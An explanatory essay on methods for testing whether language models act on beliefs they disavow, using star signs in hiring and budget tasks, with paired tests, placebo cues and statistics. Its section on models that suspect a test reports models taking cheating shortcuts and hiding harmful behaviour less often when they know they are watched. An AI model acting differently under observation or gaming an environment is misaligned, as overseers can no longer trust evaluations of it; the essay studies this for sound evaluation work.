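A model can deny that astrology is real and still associate Virgos with careful work. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) prints similarly inconsistent answers from an early model. The model answered that the position of the Sun at birth has no impact on personality, but it also described Libras, who are people born when the Sun is in a particular position, as "known for being kind, fair, and diplomatic". It also wrote that people with type O blood make the best CEOs.

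Developers have since trained models to handle such questions better. In *Truth Forest* (2023), LLaMA 2-Chat answered the question about CEOs by saying that no scientific evidence supports any such link. This corrected the answer to a direct question, but it may not have changed how the model treats a blood type listed in a file.

The Libra answer also shows why open questions need a scoring rule. "Known for being kind" is true if it only describes Libras' reputation. A sample answer in *NegativePrompt* (2024) describes people with type A blood as well-organized, patient and responsible, then adds that no scientific evidence supports any of this. A scorer counting trait words would mark it as belief, while one looking for a disclaimer would mark it as disbelief. A reasonable rule is to count only direct claims about people, not claims attributed to a theory or tradition. Open questions are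 worth this extra work. *Framing the Narrative* (2026), a study of political bias, adds them to its agree-disagree items because models may tend to agree, and because open answers are closer to how people normally use a chatbot.

A model's general opinions can also be a poor guide to its particular judgments. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave models a Swiss political questionnaire and then had them vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, using the government's official summaries. The models mostly agreed with left-wing parties on the questionnaire but with the centre on the referendums. A model's questionnaire position did not predict the direction of its votes, though eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Political questions also differ from astrology in that they have no agreed right answer.

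Using the word "astrology" in a question can also bias the answer. *GYROval* suggests that explicit wording lets models recognise what a question is testing and give the socially desirable answer. A model can easily tell what "Is astrology real?" is testing, and may say no because that is the desirable answer.

### A question shaped like the decision

A better question asks for the prediction that an employer would need:

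*A firm hires 100 accountants born on 20 August, who are Leos, and 100 born on 25 August, who are Virgos. The two groups have the same qualifications and experience. How many in each group will get a good performance rating after one year?*

The *stated effect* is the model's answer for Virgos minus its answer for Leos, in percentage points. If the model answers 70 for both, the stated effect is zero. If it answers 73 for Virgos and 70 for Leos, the stated effect is three points in favor of Virgos, regardless of its answers about astrology in general. The birth dates are five days apart, so relative age and season can't justify a difference. The definition of success should match the one in the decision task, since a model's answers might imply that star signs affect supervisors' opinions but not the quality of the work.

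It matters whether the stated effect is exactly zero, because even a one-point advantage is a reason to choose the Virgo every time two applicants are tied. A model that favours Virgos contradicts itself only if its stated effect is zero or against Virgos.

The model can also recognise this question as a test, because seeing the two groups side by side makes it clear that "the same" is the safe answer. Researchers can avoid this by asking about the Leos in one set of conversations and the Virgos in another, then comparing the averages. If the difference is zero when the groups appear together but four points when they appear separately, the model's stated beliefs are inconsistent even before it makes a decision.

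The separate version has to be precise enough to detect small differences. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), which used models to predict people's answers about retirement and financial risk, found that answers bunched around a few values when the models had to choose a multiple of ten. Rounding could hide a three-point effect, so the model should be free to give any whole number. The question also needs many repetitions. If single answers vary with a standard deviation of 6 points, then with 100 answers per sign, the difference between two signs has a standard error of 6 × √(2/100), or about 0.85 points, and a 95% margin of about ±1.7 points. With 400 answers per sign, the margin is about ±0.8 points.

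### Repeating the question

Those repetitions count in full only if each comes from a fresh conversation. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, then sampled several probability estimates from each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the estimates for a case came from which piece of reasoning the model had started from. When *m* answers share their reasoning and a fraction *ρ* of the variation comes from it, they are worth

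*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent answers. With *m* = 10 and *ρ* = 0.5, that is 1.8. Ten answers from one line of reasoning are worth less than two from separate conversations.

Earlier questions in a conversation can also change a model's answer. In another part of *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Claude Haiku 4.5 played survey participants whose trusted expert could not explain a belief they held. Its confidence in scientific beliefs fell by 0.83 points when the science questions came first and by 1.95 when they followed questions about religion. A researcher who asks about astrology, graphology and learning styles in one conversation may get a different answer about graphology than one who asks about it alone.

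The wording should vary too, so that the result doesn't depend on one phrase. So should the language, if the agent will work in more than one. Barmettler put the same referendums to each model in German, French, Italian and Romansh. GPT-5.4 gave the same vote in all four languages 98% of the time, but a Mistral model did so only 50% of the time. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) reports systematic instability across languages in four models' answers to factual questions as well, even with repeated sampling and randomised wording. The lore about Virgos also differs between Chinese and English, so a model's denial in English doesn't show what it believes when it reads a résumé in Chinese.

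The answers also have to come from the same version of the model that makes the decisions. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked four families of models to rate the credibility of an ethnonationalist pseudoscientific theory. The fast versions of Grok, which most users of the social network X get by default, scored it 70 to 75, while all the other models scored it between 15 and 40. The models performed about equally well on control questions about accepted and refuted claims in biology, so a check on well-known facts would not have revealed the difference.

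## Building a decision task that shows whether a cue matters

After recording the model's stated belief about Leos and Virgos, researchers can ask it to choose among applicants. In a *paired-variant test*, the model receives two versions of one case that differ only in the cue, and the researchers compare its decisions. Social scientists have tested human employers this way for at least fifty years, usually by changing the name on a job application.

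For the accountants, one version of the database lists an applicant as "20 August 1995, Leo" and the other as "25 August 1995, Virgo". The rest of the file and the other applicants are the same in both. If the model shortlists the applicant in one version but not the other, the two versions are a *discordant pair*. The *cue effect* is the applicant's shortlisting rate in Virgo versions minus the rate in Leo versions, in percentage points.

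### Making the pairs

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, ran a test of this kind on real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. They used the résumés and transcribed interviews of 801 applicants. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, by changing details such as the name and pronouns. They also removed anything that might contradict the new identity, such as a mention of a husband or wife. A star-sign test needs the same care with details that could contradict the assigned sign, such as a cover letter that mentions turning 30 in March or an email address that begins with "leo".

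The researchers then asked the models to state the race and gender of the altered applicants, and in most cases more than 90% of the answers matched the intended identity. Someone testing star signs should likewise ask for the applicant's sign in a separate session. If the model can't identify the sign, the tester can't tell from its decisions whether it would act on a belief in astrology.

Researchers who can't get real applications can create realistic ones. For *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) started with data from a European freelance marketplace and picked plausible values for each attribute, such as skills, experience, daily rate and client ratings. They generated every combination, which gave 10,800 profiles, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored each profile against 16 project descriptions. Because the attributes varied independently, a regression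 could estimate the weight of each one, meaning how much the score changes when only that attribute does. A simple weighted sum accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Adding a star sign to this design would let researchers compare its weight with that of a year of experience or a lower daily rate. But testing two signs would double the 172,800 cases, and testing all twelve would take the total past two million.

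Each version needs a fresh session, because a model that sees both can identify which detail changed. The sessions should also alternate between the two versions. If all the Leo sessions run on Monday and all the Virgo sessions on Tuesday, a model update in between could be mistaken for an effect of the cue.

How often to repeat each case depends on how consistent the model is. Hoffmann and colleagues scored every case three times, and the score changed in only 2.48% of them. With a model that consistent, researchers learn far more from adding a new applicant than from rerunning an old one. Running some identical versions twice is still useful because it shows how often the model's answer changes when the input does not.

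For each run, the researchers should record the decision, the files that the agent opened and any reasoning it wrote. Refusals and unusable answers belong in the record too, in case one version produces more of them. The written reasons can't replace the comparison of decisions. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, models sometimes acknowledged that two candidates were equally qualified and then chose one for its "better formatting", although the formatting was similar. (Researchers can also search automatically for influences that the reasoning leaves out, as some of the experiments in a later section do.)

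### Where to put the cue

Few applicants write "Virgo" on a CV, so besides inferring a rough birth date, a model could reasonably treat it as evidence of poor judgment or, for some jobs, of a sense of humour.

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) may show an effect of this kind. Twenty-two models chose between pairs of CVs for the same profession, with pronouns such as "she/her" after one candidate's name. The models chose the candidate with pronouns 53.0% of the time, and pronouns helped both men and women. The candidates' first names already indicated their gender, so the pronouns added little information about it. The pronouns may have suggested something about the candidate's attitudes, or any extra text might have helped.

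The star sign should therefore go in a field the candidate did not fill in, such as a column the firm's software calculates from the date of birth. Likewise, a graphologist's report should be one the firm orders for every applicant. Everyone in the database should have an entry in both versions, so that only the value changes.

This solves one problem, but the model may now use the sign out of deference to the employer who maintains the column. Researchers can test for this by varying how deliberate the column looks. In one condition, the sign could appear on a sheet headed "Selection criteria". In another, it could appear in a bulk export from the payroll provider, next to parking permits and safety boot sizes. If the sign affects decisions only in the first condition, the model is probably deferring to the employer.

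Placement also determines whether an agent sees the cue. If the star signs are in a separate file and the agent submits its shortlist without opening that file, the signs can't have influenced the result. A small cue effect could therefore mean that the agent ignores star signs or that it rarely looks at them, and researchers can tell which by checking the log of opened files. An agent that opens the file only when two applicants are close may be looking for a tie-breaker.

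### Placebo cues and the lore

Even if Virgos do better than Leos, the model might show a similar preference between any two labels. To check this, the researchers run the same paired test with a *placebo cue*, an equally irrelevant detail with no lore attached. Here it could be a column called "Payroll group" with the entries "Lyra" and "Corvus", which are constellations outside the zodiac.

Rozado found that arbitrary labels can matter. When "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" replaced the names on the CVs, the models chose A 52.3% of the time and B 47.7%. Of the 22 models, 12 significantly favoured A and two favoured B. If the labels had been star signs, this gap of 4.6 points would have looked like a substantial cue effect.

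The letters A and B imply a ranking, which may explain the preference, and other labels can have connotations too. Lyra might suggest music, for example, and Corvus might suggest a crow. Researchers therefore need more than one placebo pair. With about ten, they can see how large the effects of arbitrary labels usually are and check whether the difference between Virgo and Leo is larger. They should also run the files with no extra column to see whether adding any text at all changes the decisions, for instance by making the model reject more people.

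The other check is whether the effect changes with the job in the way astrology predicts. Astrologers describe Virgos as careful and Leos as confident and outgoing, so a model acting on those descriptions should favour Virgos for accounting and Leos for sales. Suppose Virgos have an advantage of 2.4 points for accounting jobs. If they have a disadvantage of 1.8 points for sales jobs, the two effects differ by 4.2 points in the predicted direction. If they instead have an advantage of 2.2 points for sales jobs, the model seems to prefer Virgos, or the word "Virgo", whatever the job.

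The researchers need to write down the predicted direction for each job before they run the test, because astrologers associate so many traits with every sign that someone could find a reason for almost any result afterwards. The predictions also have to match the language of the test.

Passing the lore test doesn't show that the model believes in astrology, because association alone would produce the same pattern. A placebo with similar connotations, such as a payroll group called "Precision", can help distinguish belief from association.

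### A worked example

Suppose researchers run 1,000 applicants for accounting jobs, each in a Leo version and a Virgo version, with these invented results:

| | Leo version shortlisted | Leo version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Virgo version shortlisted** | 210 | 62 |
| **Virgo version rejected** | 38 | 690 |

The model shortlists 272 Virgo versions and 248 Leo versions, so the cue effect is 27.2% − 24.8% = 2.4 percentage points. In 900 of the pairs, the model makes the same decision on both versions. In the other 100 pairs, which are discordant, it shortlists only the Virgo version in 62 and only the Leo version in 38.

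McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only the discordant pairs. If the sign doesn't matter, each of these is as likely to favour the Leo as the Virgo, so the expected split is 50 to 50. With *b* pairs favouring one version and *c* favouring the other, the test statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (62 − 38)² / 100 = 5.76

If the sign had no effect, the probability of a statistic at least this large would be about 0.016, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

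But the researchers may have tested more than one pair of signs. The zodiac has twelve boundaries between neighbouring signs, and at each one they can compare birth dates a few days apart. If no sign has any effect, twelve independent comparisons at a threshold of 0.05 still have a 46% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction is a simple remedy that divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.05 / 12, or about 0.0042. A p-value of 0.016 is above that threshold, so it is not significant after the correction.

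If the researchers had committed in advance to testing only Virgo against Leo, the same data would have passed, so they have to fix the list of comparisons before seeing any results. Failing the test also doesn't show that signs have no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the cue effect runs from about 0.4 to 4.4 points, and showing no effect requires a different test, which the section on reducing these effects covers.

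How many pairs would be enough? The answer depends on the share of pairs that are discordant, *p*, and the size of the effect to detect, *δ*. A good approximation is

*n* ≈ (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² · *p* / *δ*²

where *z*₁ is set by the significance threshold and *z*₂ by the *power*, which is the probability of detecting an effect of that size if it exists. For a threshold of 0.0042, *z*₁ is 2.87, and for 80% power, *z*₂ is 0.84. If 10% of pairs are discordant and the true effect is 2.4 points,

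*n* ≈ (2.87 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.024² ≈ 2,400 pairs

A single planned comparison at the 0.05 threshold would need about 1,400 pairs. Detecting a one-point effect across all twelve comparisons would take nearly 14,000 pairs per comparison.

### What the discordant pairs mean

The evidence that the sign influenced decisions is the imbalance between 62 and 38, not the existence of discordant pairs. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a borderline applicant might get in on one run and not on the next. If a fifth of the applicants each have a 50% chance of getting in and the model is certain about the rest, 10% of pairs will be discordant even when the sign has no effect.

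An average effect of 2.4 points over all applicants can be an effect of 12 points for the borderline ones. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 applicants are borderline, and the model shortlists each of them with a probability of 56% as a Virgo and 44% as a Leo, while the other 800 get the same decision under either sign. We would then expect about 63 discordant pairs that favour the Virgo and 39 that favour the Leo, almost exactly as in the example.

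Researchers can save a lot of runs by testing only borderline applicants. If half the pairs are discordant and the effect is 12 points, the formula gives about 480 pairs instead of 2,400. They could find these applicants by running the task several times without star signs and keeping those the model shortlists in some runs but not others. The cue effect then applies only to borderline cases, and the researchers have to say so in the write-up.

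McNemar's test assumes that the pairs are independent. If researchers run 100 applicants ten times each, the 1,000 resulting pairs may contain much less information than pairs from 1,000 different applicants, and the p-value will be too small. Gaebler and colleagues dealt with this by treating all the versions of one real application as a cluster when they calculated their margins of error. It is simpler to average the ten results for each applicant and analyse the 100 averages.

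The wording of the task can also affect the result. Gaebler and colleagues had a model translate their instructions into a foreign language and back, which kept the meaning but changed some words, such as "teacher" to "educator". The differences by race and gender varied only slightly across four such rewordings. A star-sign test could use the same method.

### Allowing the model not to choose

A shortlist of five forces the model to break ties. If it could leave a place open or ask a person to decide, it might do so instead of using the star sign. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tested this with pairs of equally qualified candidates who differed in details that signalled race or gender. For software-engineering jobs, GPT-5 declined to choose between them in 98% of pairs, but the small model Gemma 3 12B declined in only 37%.

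The task is more informative when run both with and without an option to decline. A cue effect without that option shows which way the model leans when it has to pick someone. If the effect persists when the model can decline, that is stronger evidence that it treats the sign as a reason. But an agent recruiting for a real firm often can't decline, so the forced choice may be more realistic.

The model also has to be able to recognise a better applicant. Otherwise its choices are weak evidence of its beliefs, because it may not be choosing for the stated goal. The same paper used pairs in which one résumé had all the relevant qualifications of the other and at least one more. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in about 90% of pairs when they differed by one qualification and 99% when they differed by three. Llama 3.3 70B chose the better candidate in only about half of the pairs that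 differed by one qualification, mostly because it declined to choose.

Unequal pairs can also show how strongly a star sign affects the model's choice. The researchers could give the Leo one extra qualification and see whether the Virgo still gets the place. A cue that only breaks ties will have no effect once the Leo is slightly better qualified. If the Virgo still often wins, the firm is losing better-qualified candidates because of their star signs.

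### Dividing a budget

A shortlist shows only whether an applicant is above or below the cutoff, but when an agent divides money, a slight preference can show up in every decision. *EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard et al., 2026) uses simulated business environments that can serve as a template for this kind of task. The agent calls *getter tools* to learn about its situation, such as its budget or the list of workers. It then uses an *action tool* to submit a purchase plan or an assignment of tasks. The environment calculates the consequences and moves on to the next of 100 periods.

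In a test of star signs, the agent could divide €60,000 of training money among six salespeople, with the stated goal of getting the highest total sales next year. It has tools to check the budget, list the employees, read an employee's record and submit the division. Each record contains past sales, experience and star sign. Two of the employees have near-identical records. In one version of the task, the first is a Leo and the second a Virgo, and in the other they swap signs.

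The outcome is each employee's share of the budget. Suppose that, over 200 different teams, the two employees get an average of 1.4 percentage points (€840) more per person when they are Leos. If this difference varies between teams with a standard deviation of 6 points, its standard error is 6 / √200, or about 0.42 points, so 200 pairs are enough to put the effect more than three standard errors from zero. The analysis should count each team once, rather than each employee, because the shares add up to 100% and a larger share for one person leaves less for everyone else.

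The task can reveal a cue's effect only if the agent treats employees differently. If it gives everyone €10,000, researchers can't tell whether the cue matters. They can offer a few grants of fixed size, so that some employees must go without, or have the agent assign better and worse sales territories instead. To test for belief in learning styles, they could have the agent assign each employee to a course taught with diagrams or one taught by lecture, with the goal of maximizing the total exam score.

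Fish and colleagues also show how to check whether a model's choices are meaningful. Their *litmus tests* measure how a model trades off conflicting goals, such as efficiency and equality when it assigns tasks to workers. With each result they report a *competency score*, which measures how well the model does when it has a single clear goal, and a *reliability score*, which measures how consistent its choices are. Most recent models scored high on both. In the training example, a competency check would remove the star signs and give the agent a team for which one division is clearly best.

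A simulation has an advantage over real applications because the researchers write the rule that determines next year's sales and can ensure that star signs don't affect it, either directly or through age at school. But the agent doesn't know the rule and may reasonably rely on assumptions from the real world, so the precautions about birth dates still apply.

If the task runs over several periods, the agent might find a chance pattern in the sales figures, as the models did with invented ethnic groups in the hiring game. Its later decisions would then reflect that pattern as well as the beliefs it started with. To measure only the existing beliefs, researchers can use the first period's decision or withhold the sales figures.

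### The order of the applicants

Models can favour an applicant because of the applicant's position in the list. In Rozado's main experiment, the 22 models made about 30,700 choices between two CVs and picked the one that came first 63.5% of the time. This preference was significant in 21 of the models. The exception, a version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, preferred the second CV.

The first position had a 27-point advantage over the second. Women had an advantage of about 14 points over men in the same experiment, and the star sign in the worked example had an effect of 2.4. If a researcher always put the Virgo first, a model whose choices don't depend on star signs could appear to strongly favour Virgos.

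To prevent this, researchers should randomize the order of the database for each applicant and use that same order for both versions of the pair. Position then can't create a difference between the Leo and the Virgo, but it can still hide one, because a model that takes the first suitable person it finds will shortlist an applicant at the top of the list under either sign. The applicant should therefore appear near the top in some pairs and near the bottom in others. An agent that opens files one at a time chooses its own order, which the researchers can't set but can recover from the log.

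Scoring applicants one at a time avoids the problem but may also remove the effect. When Rozado's models rated each CV separately from 1 to 10, the difference between men's and women's ratings was negligible overall and not significant for any individual model. Direct comparisons are evidently more sensitive, but they put the two signs next to each other, which makes it easier for the model to infer the purpose of the test. Changing one applicant in a longer list is a reasonable compromise.

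### Cases that are too neat

The applicants in these experiments are often more alike than real ones. Rozado had models write both the CVs and the job descriptions, which produced closely matched candidates. Close matches make small influences visible, but they probably exaggerate how often those influences would decide a real case. Rozado argues that employers usually do end up with a few similar finalists. That is a good reason to test close cases, but it doesn't show that every vacancy produces them.

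Combining attributes at random creates the opposite problem. Hoffmann and colleagues included every combination of experience, reputation and price, whether or not such a freelancer is likely to exist. They reasonably accepted this in order to isolate the weight the model gives each attribute, but it makes the profiles less suitable for estimating how many people a firm would wrongly reject.

Synthetic résumés also make candidates' qualifications easier to compare. When *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* used anonymised résumés from a Reddit forum instead, models chose the better candidate nine percentage points less often on average. A model that struggles to compare qualifications might rely more on a simple label, or it might decline to choose more often. Researchers should therefore repeat at least part of a star-sign test on real résumés.

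Even then, the result may not carry over to another employer. Gaebler and colleagues found that models rated women and racial minorities moderately higher, but they note that some other studies found the reverse. To see whether the Texas district mattered, they replaced its name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia and got similar results. A comparable check for the accountants would keep the same files but change the employer from a marketing agency to a bank.

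### Models that suspect a test

A personnel database with a column for star signs looks odd, so a model may suspect that someone is testing it. This matters only if the suspicion changes what the model does.

When Anthropic audited its model Claude Mythos 5.2, it looked for signs of such changes in the model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the reviewers linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But Anthropic said little about how much behaviour changed as a result, or in which direction.

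One way to measure the change is to tell the model that it is in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this in an environment that tempts models to cheat, by adding a line at the start of the prompt that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut in 7% of runs, down from 34%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The work covers one environment, and peralice describes it as tentative and done in a couple of days.

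In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that a model's guess about the purpose of a test can matter more than its awareness of being in one. They compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety evaluations and in real use, and all six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured substantially improved its performance, and telling it the wrong purpose made its performance substantially worse. The line in peralice's experiment came close to naming the test's purpose, which may be why it affected Fable 5.2 so much.

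If a model suspects it is being tested, a cue's effect could look smaller or larger than it really is. A model that correctly guesses that the test is about astrology will probably ignore the star signs, so the researchers will underestimate their influence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes a similar pattern with covert harmful behaviour, which increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. A model might instead guess that the test checks whether it uses all the information the employer supplied, and could then give the star sign more weight than it would in a real job.

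The same method can test for both. Researchers could run some pairs with no added line, some with a line that mentions a benchmark, and some with a line that says the benchmark checks for the use of irrelevant information. If the cue effect is 2.4 points in the first group and near zero in the last, the model can ignore star signs when told about the check, and its result without the line depends on what it assumed about the task. Researchers can also read the agent's reasoning for guesses about the task's purpose, although the reasoning may leave some out. This check may be getting less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

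More realistic material should make the model less likely to suspect a test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from OpenAI, describes using real conversations with an earlier model, with identifying details removed, to see how a new model would behave. A hiring test could similarly start with a real recruiter's request and a real export from a personnel system, and change only the star sign. The star sign column will look less suspicious if it is one of forty, several of which are equally useless.

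## Comparing what the model says with what it chooses

Suppose the firm's model predicts the same number of good accountants among Leos as among Virgos, and then shortlists applicants 2.4 percentage points more often as Virgos than as Leos. It would be natural to conclude that the model believes in astrology after all. The argument for that conclusion has three premises:

1. The model believes what it said, which is that a star sign makes no difference to how well someone will do the job.
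2. The model chooses the applicants it expects to do the job best.
3. A model that has this belief and chooses in this way will make the same decision whichever sign is in the file.

The model's decisions changed with the sign, so at least one premise is false, whether about its stated belief, its goal, or the step from belief to choice. McNemar's test can establish the change, but not which premise to reject. To conclude from the cue effect that the model treats the sign as evidence, we would have to rule out the goal and the step from belief to choice as explanations.

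### Goals and mistakes

Models are poor at describing their own goals. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave patient records to GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. For each patient, each model reported the probability of an illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. The researchers then calculated which weights on the possible outcomes would best explain the decisions. For example, a model that diagnoses the illness whenever its probability exceeds 20% acts as if missing a case were four times as bad as a false alarm. All the models struggled to state the weights that fitted their own decisions and to adopt weights that the researchers specified.

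A hiring model may weigh outcomes differently from the employer, for example by putting more weight on avoiding a bad accountant than on finding an excellent one. This can't explain a preference for Virgos if the model believes that the sign carries no information about performance, because the sign is then irrelevant to both aims. A difference in goals could explain the preference only if the model had an aim that involved the sign itself, such as pleasing an employer who seems to want Virgos, which would be deference.

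A model can also fail to act on something it correctly reports. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the small model gpt-oss-20b move through a grid with walls, a key and a locked door. In three failures they examined, the model correctly reported that its chosen direction was blocked but moved that way anyway. They also estimated how much value the model lost by taking actions that didn't fit its apparent beliefs and preferences. Over 3,194 decisions, the average loss was 0.467 when the model had to act immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned first. A test of star signs might therefore give different results with and without reasoning, and is worth running both ways.

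*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in three social dilemmas, models favoured their own payoff more strongly than their answers to separate preference questions implied. Treating the choices as the result of both preferences and imperfect decision-making improved the predictions.

Such mistakes make it harder to infer a belief from any single choice. But random mistakes would favour Leos as often as Virgos, so they don't explain why 62 discordant pairs favoured the Virgo and only 38 favoured the Leo.

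### Ties

The third premise is false when two applicants are tied. If they have the same record and the model treats star signs as uninformative, it predicts the same performance from both, so neither its belief nor its goal settles the choice. It could pick at random, take the first name on the list or always take the Virgo, and the firm could expect equally good accountants. Someone who thinks astrology is nonsense could therefore use it to break ties without contradicting that belief, although Leos could reasonably object to losing every tie.

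The paired-variant test is most sensitive when applicants are close to the cutoff, so the whole average effect of 2.4 points could come from ties. Even a preference that changes with the job, as astrology predicts, could come from association rather than belief in astrology.

Candidates with unequal qualifications provide better evidence, because a model that picks a Virgo over a better-qualified Leo is putting star sign ahead of expected performance.

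In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson gave eight 2024 language models ten predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. Each model then bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm to make the next prediction. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The algorithm had the better record in half of the trials, so a model that looked only at performance would have bet on it half the time. The models favoured the algorithm in all six tasks, choosing it about 70% of the time when the task was to predict students' performance or whether an offender would reoffend. In the reoffending task, Llama 3 8B always chose the algorithm, even when the human had the better record.

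The same models had expressed the opposite attitude when asked directly. Across 27 tasks, they rated their trust in a human expert and in an algorithm from 1 to 100, and every model rated the human higher on average, by 5 to 31 points. The ratings and the bets don't strictly contradict each other, because the models saw track records only when betting. A model might generally trust experts more but change its mind after seeing how they perform. But that can't explain why it would prefer an algorithm with a worse record.

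The result is also out of date, and a gap in one generation of models is weak evidence of a gap in the next. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Llama 4 and Claude 4.5, the models identified the stronger predictor more accurately. The difference between ratings and bets became small and reversed direction, with the models favouring algorithms slightly more in their ratings than in their bets.

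### How many months of experience is a star sign worth?

Unequal candidates also make it possible to express the influence of a star sign in units that an employer understands. Suppose the model repeatedly chooses between a Virgo and a Leo with similar records, and the researchers vary how much more experience the Leo has. They randomise the order of the two files and fit the equation

logit Pr(Virgo chosen) = *s* − *m* · *d*

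where *d* is the Leo's extra experience in months, *m* is the weight of one month and *s* is the weight of the favourable sign. If *s* is 0.10 and *m* is 0.02, the *exchange rate* is 0.10 / 0.02 = 5 months. The model is equally likely to choose a Virgo with 36 months of experience or a Leo with 41.

To compare a model's stated belief with its choices, researchers need to measure both in the same units. They can ask the model, in a separate conversation, how many extra months of experience a Leo would need to be as good a prospect as an otherwise identical Virgo. A model that rejects astrology should answer "none". If its choices treat being a Virgo as worth five extra months of experience, the gap between what it says and what it chooses is five months.

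The following invented figures show how often the model would choose the Virgo if the sign had no influence, if it only broke exact ties, and if it were worth five months.

| Leo's extra experience | No influence | Only breaks ties | Worth five months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 5 months | 47.5% | 47.5% | 50.0% |
| 12 months | 44.0% | 44.0% | 46.5% |
| 24 months | 38.2% | 38.2% | 40.6% |

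The last two columns differ only when the Leo is ahead. A model may treat even a one-month gap as a tie, so larger gaps are more informative.

The ratio is more meaningful than either weight alone. Yamin and colleagues explain that choices of this kind don't reveal the absolute size of a decision-maker's costs, because doubling both the costs and the randomness wouldn't change any choice probability. Likewise, a model with weights of 0.05 and 0.01 chooses more randomly than one with 0.10 and 0.02, but the sign counts as much as five months in both.

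The estimate is also imprecise. If the weights have independent standard errors of 0.03 for the sign and 0.002 for a month, the standard error of the exchange rate is about 5 × √(0.3² + 0.1²), or 1.6 months, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.9 to 8.1 months. If experience barely affects a model's choices, the denominator is close to zero and the exchange rate is meaningless. An extra month of experience also matters more for someone with six months than for someone with ten years, so the rate applies only to the range of experience that the researchers tested.

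Other researchers have fitted similar equations to models' choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) uses choices to infer willingness to pay, with money in place of months. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) estimates how much weight models give to attributes such as a drug's safety and efficacy.

Even a reliable exchange rate of five months doesn't prove that the model thinks Virgos perform better. The model could have a habit of picking Virgos that it overrides only when the Leo is sufficiently better. Yamin and colleagues include agents of this type in their general account of near-rational choice, and note that many methods for training language models have the same structure, trading off results against departures from a default policy. For such an agent,

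log-odds of choosing the Virgo = log(*q*₀(Virgo) / *q*₀(Leo)) + (*U*(Virgo) − *U*(Leo)) / *λ*

where *q*₀ is how often it would pick each candidate by habit, *U* is the value it expects from each, and *λ* is the strength of the habit. A habit alone could produce the weight of 0.10.

Raising the stakes might separate the two explanations. Suppose the researchers describe a much more important job, and the weight of a month of experience doubles to 0.04. If the model thinks that Virgos perform better, the weight of the sign should double too, and the exchange rate should stay at five months. If the model only has a habit, the weight of the sign should stay at 0.10, and the rate should fall to two and a half months. This test works only if the model responds to the stakes, which the researchers can check by seeing whether the weight of experience changes.

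### Do stated probabilities account for the choices?

The exchange rate compares the model's choices with a general statement about star signs. A more direct comparison uses the model's stated probability that each applicant will do well, to check whether that probability accounts for its decision.

Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of this kind. One, for *sufficiency*, checks whether a model's decision helps predict an outcome once you know its stated probability. It shouldn't if the probability reflects all the model's information about the outcome. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group. If the disease turns out to be more common in the diagnosed group, the model's decisions contain information that its probabilities don't.

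The other test is whether the probabilities guide the model's actions. As its stated probability of illness rises, the model should shift toward actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. With only two actions, it should diagnose more often. If there is a third option, such as deferring, the researchers check whether any ranking of the actions makes the overall shift consistent.

They applied both tests to four diagnostic tasks, covering heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. For each task they sampled 200 cases with five repetitions. They tested GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, which gave 16 combinations of model and task.

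Sufficiency failed in all 16 combinations. To measure how badly it failed, the researchers predicted the true diagnoses from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. Nine combinations clearly passed the test for guiding action, six were consistent with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on fever clearly failed.

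Passing both tests would show only that the model behaves like a near-rational agent with the stated belief. A model could pass the sufficiency test by choosing actions at random and reporting random probabilities. Neither test rules out that the model is a sophisticated agent that deliberately misreports its beliefs.

The sufficiency test has a more specific problem when applied to astrology, because star signs don't predict job performance. Using the sign won't help a model predict who does well, so a model could shortlist every Virgo it considers borderline and still get a perfect result on the test.

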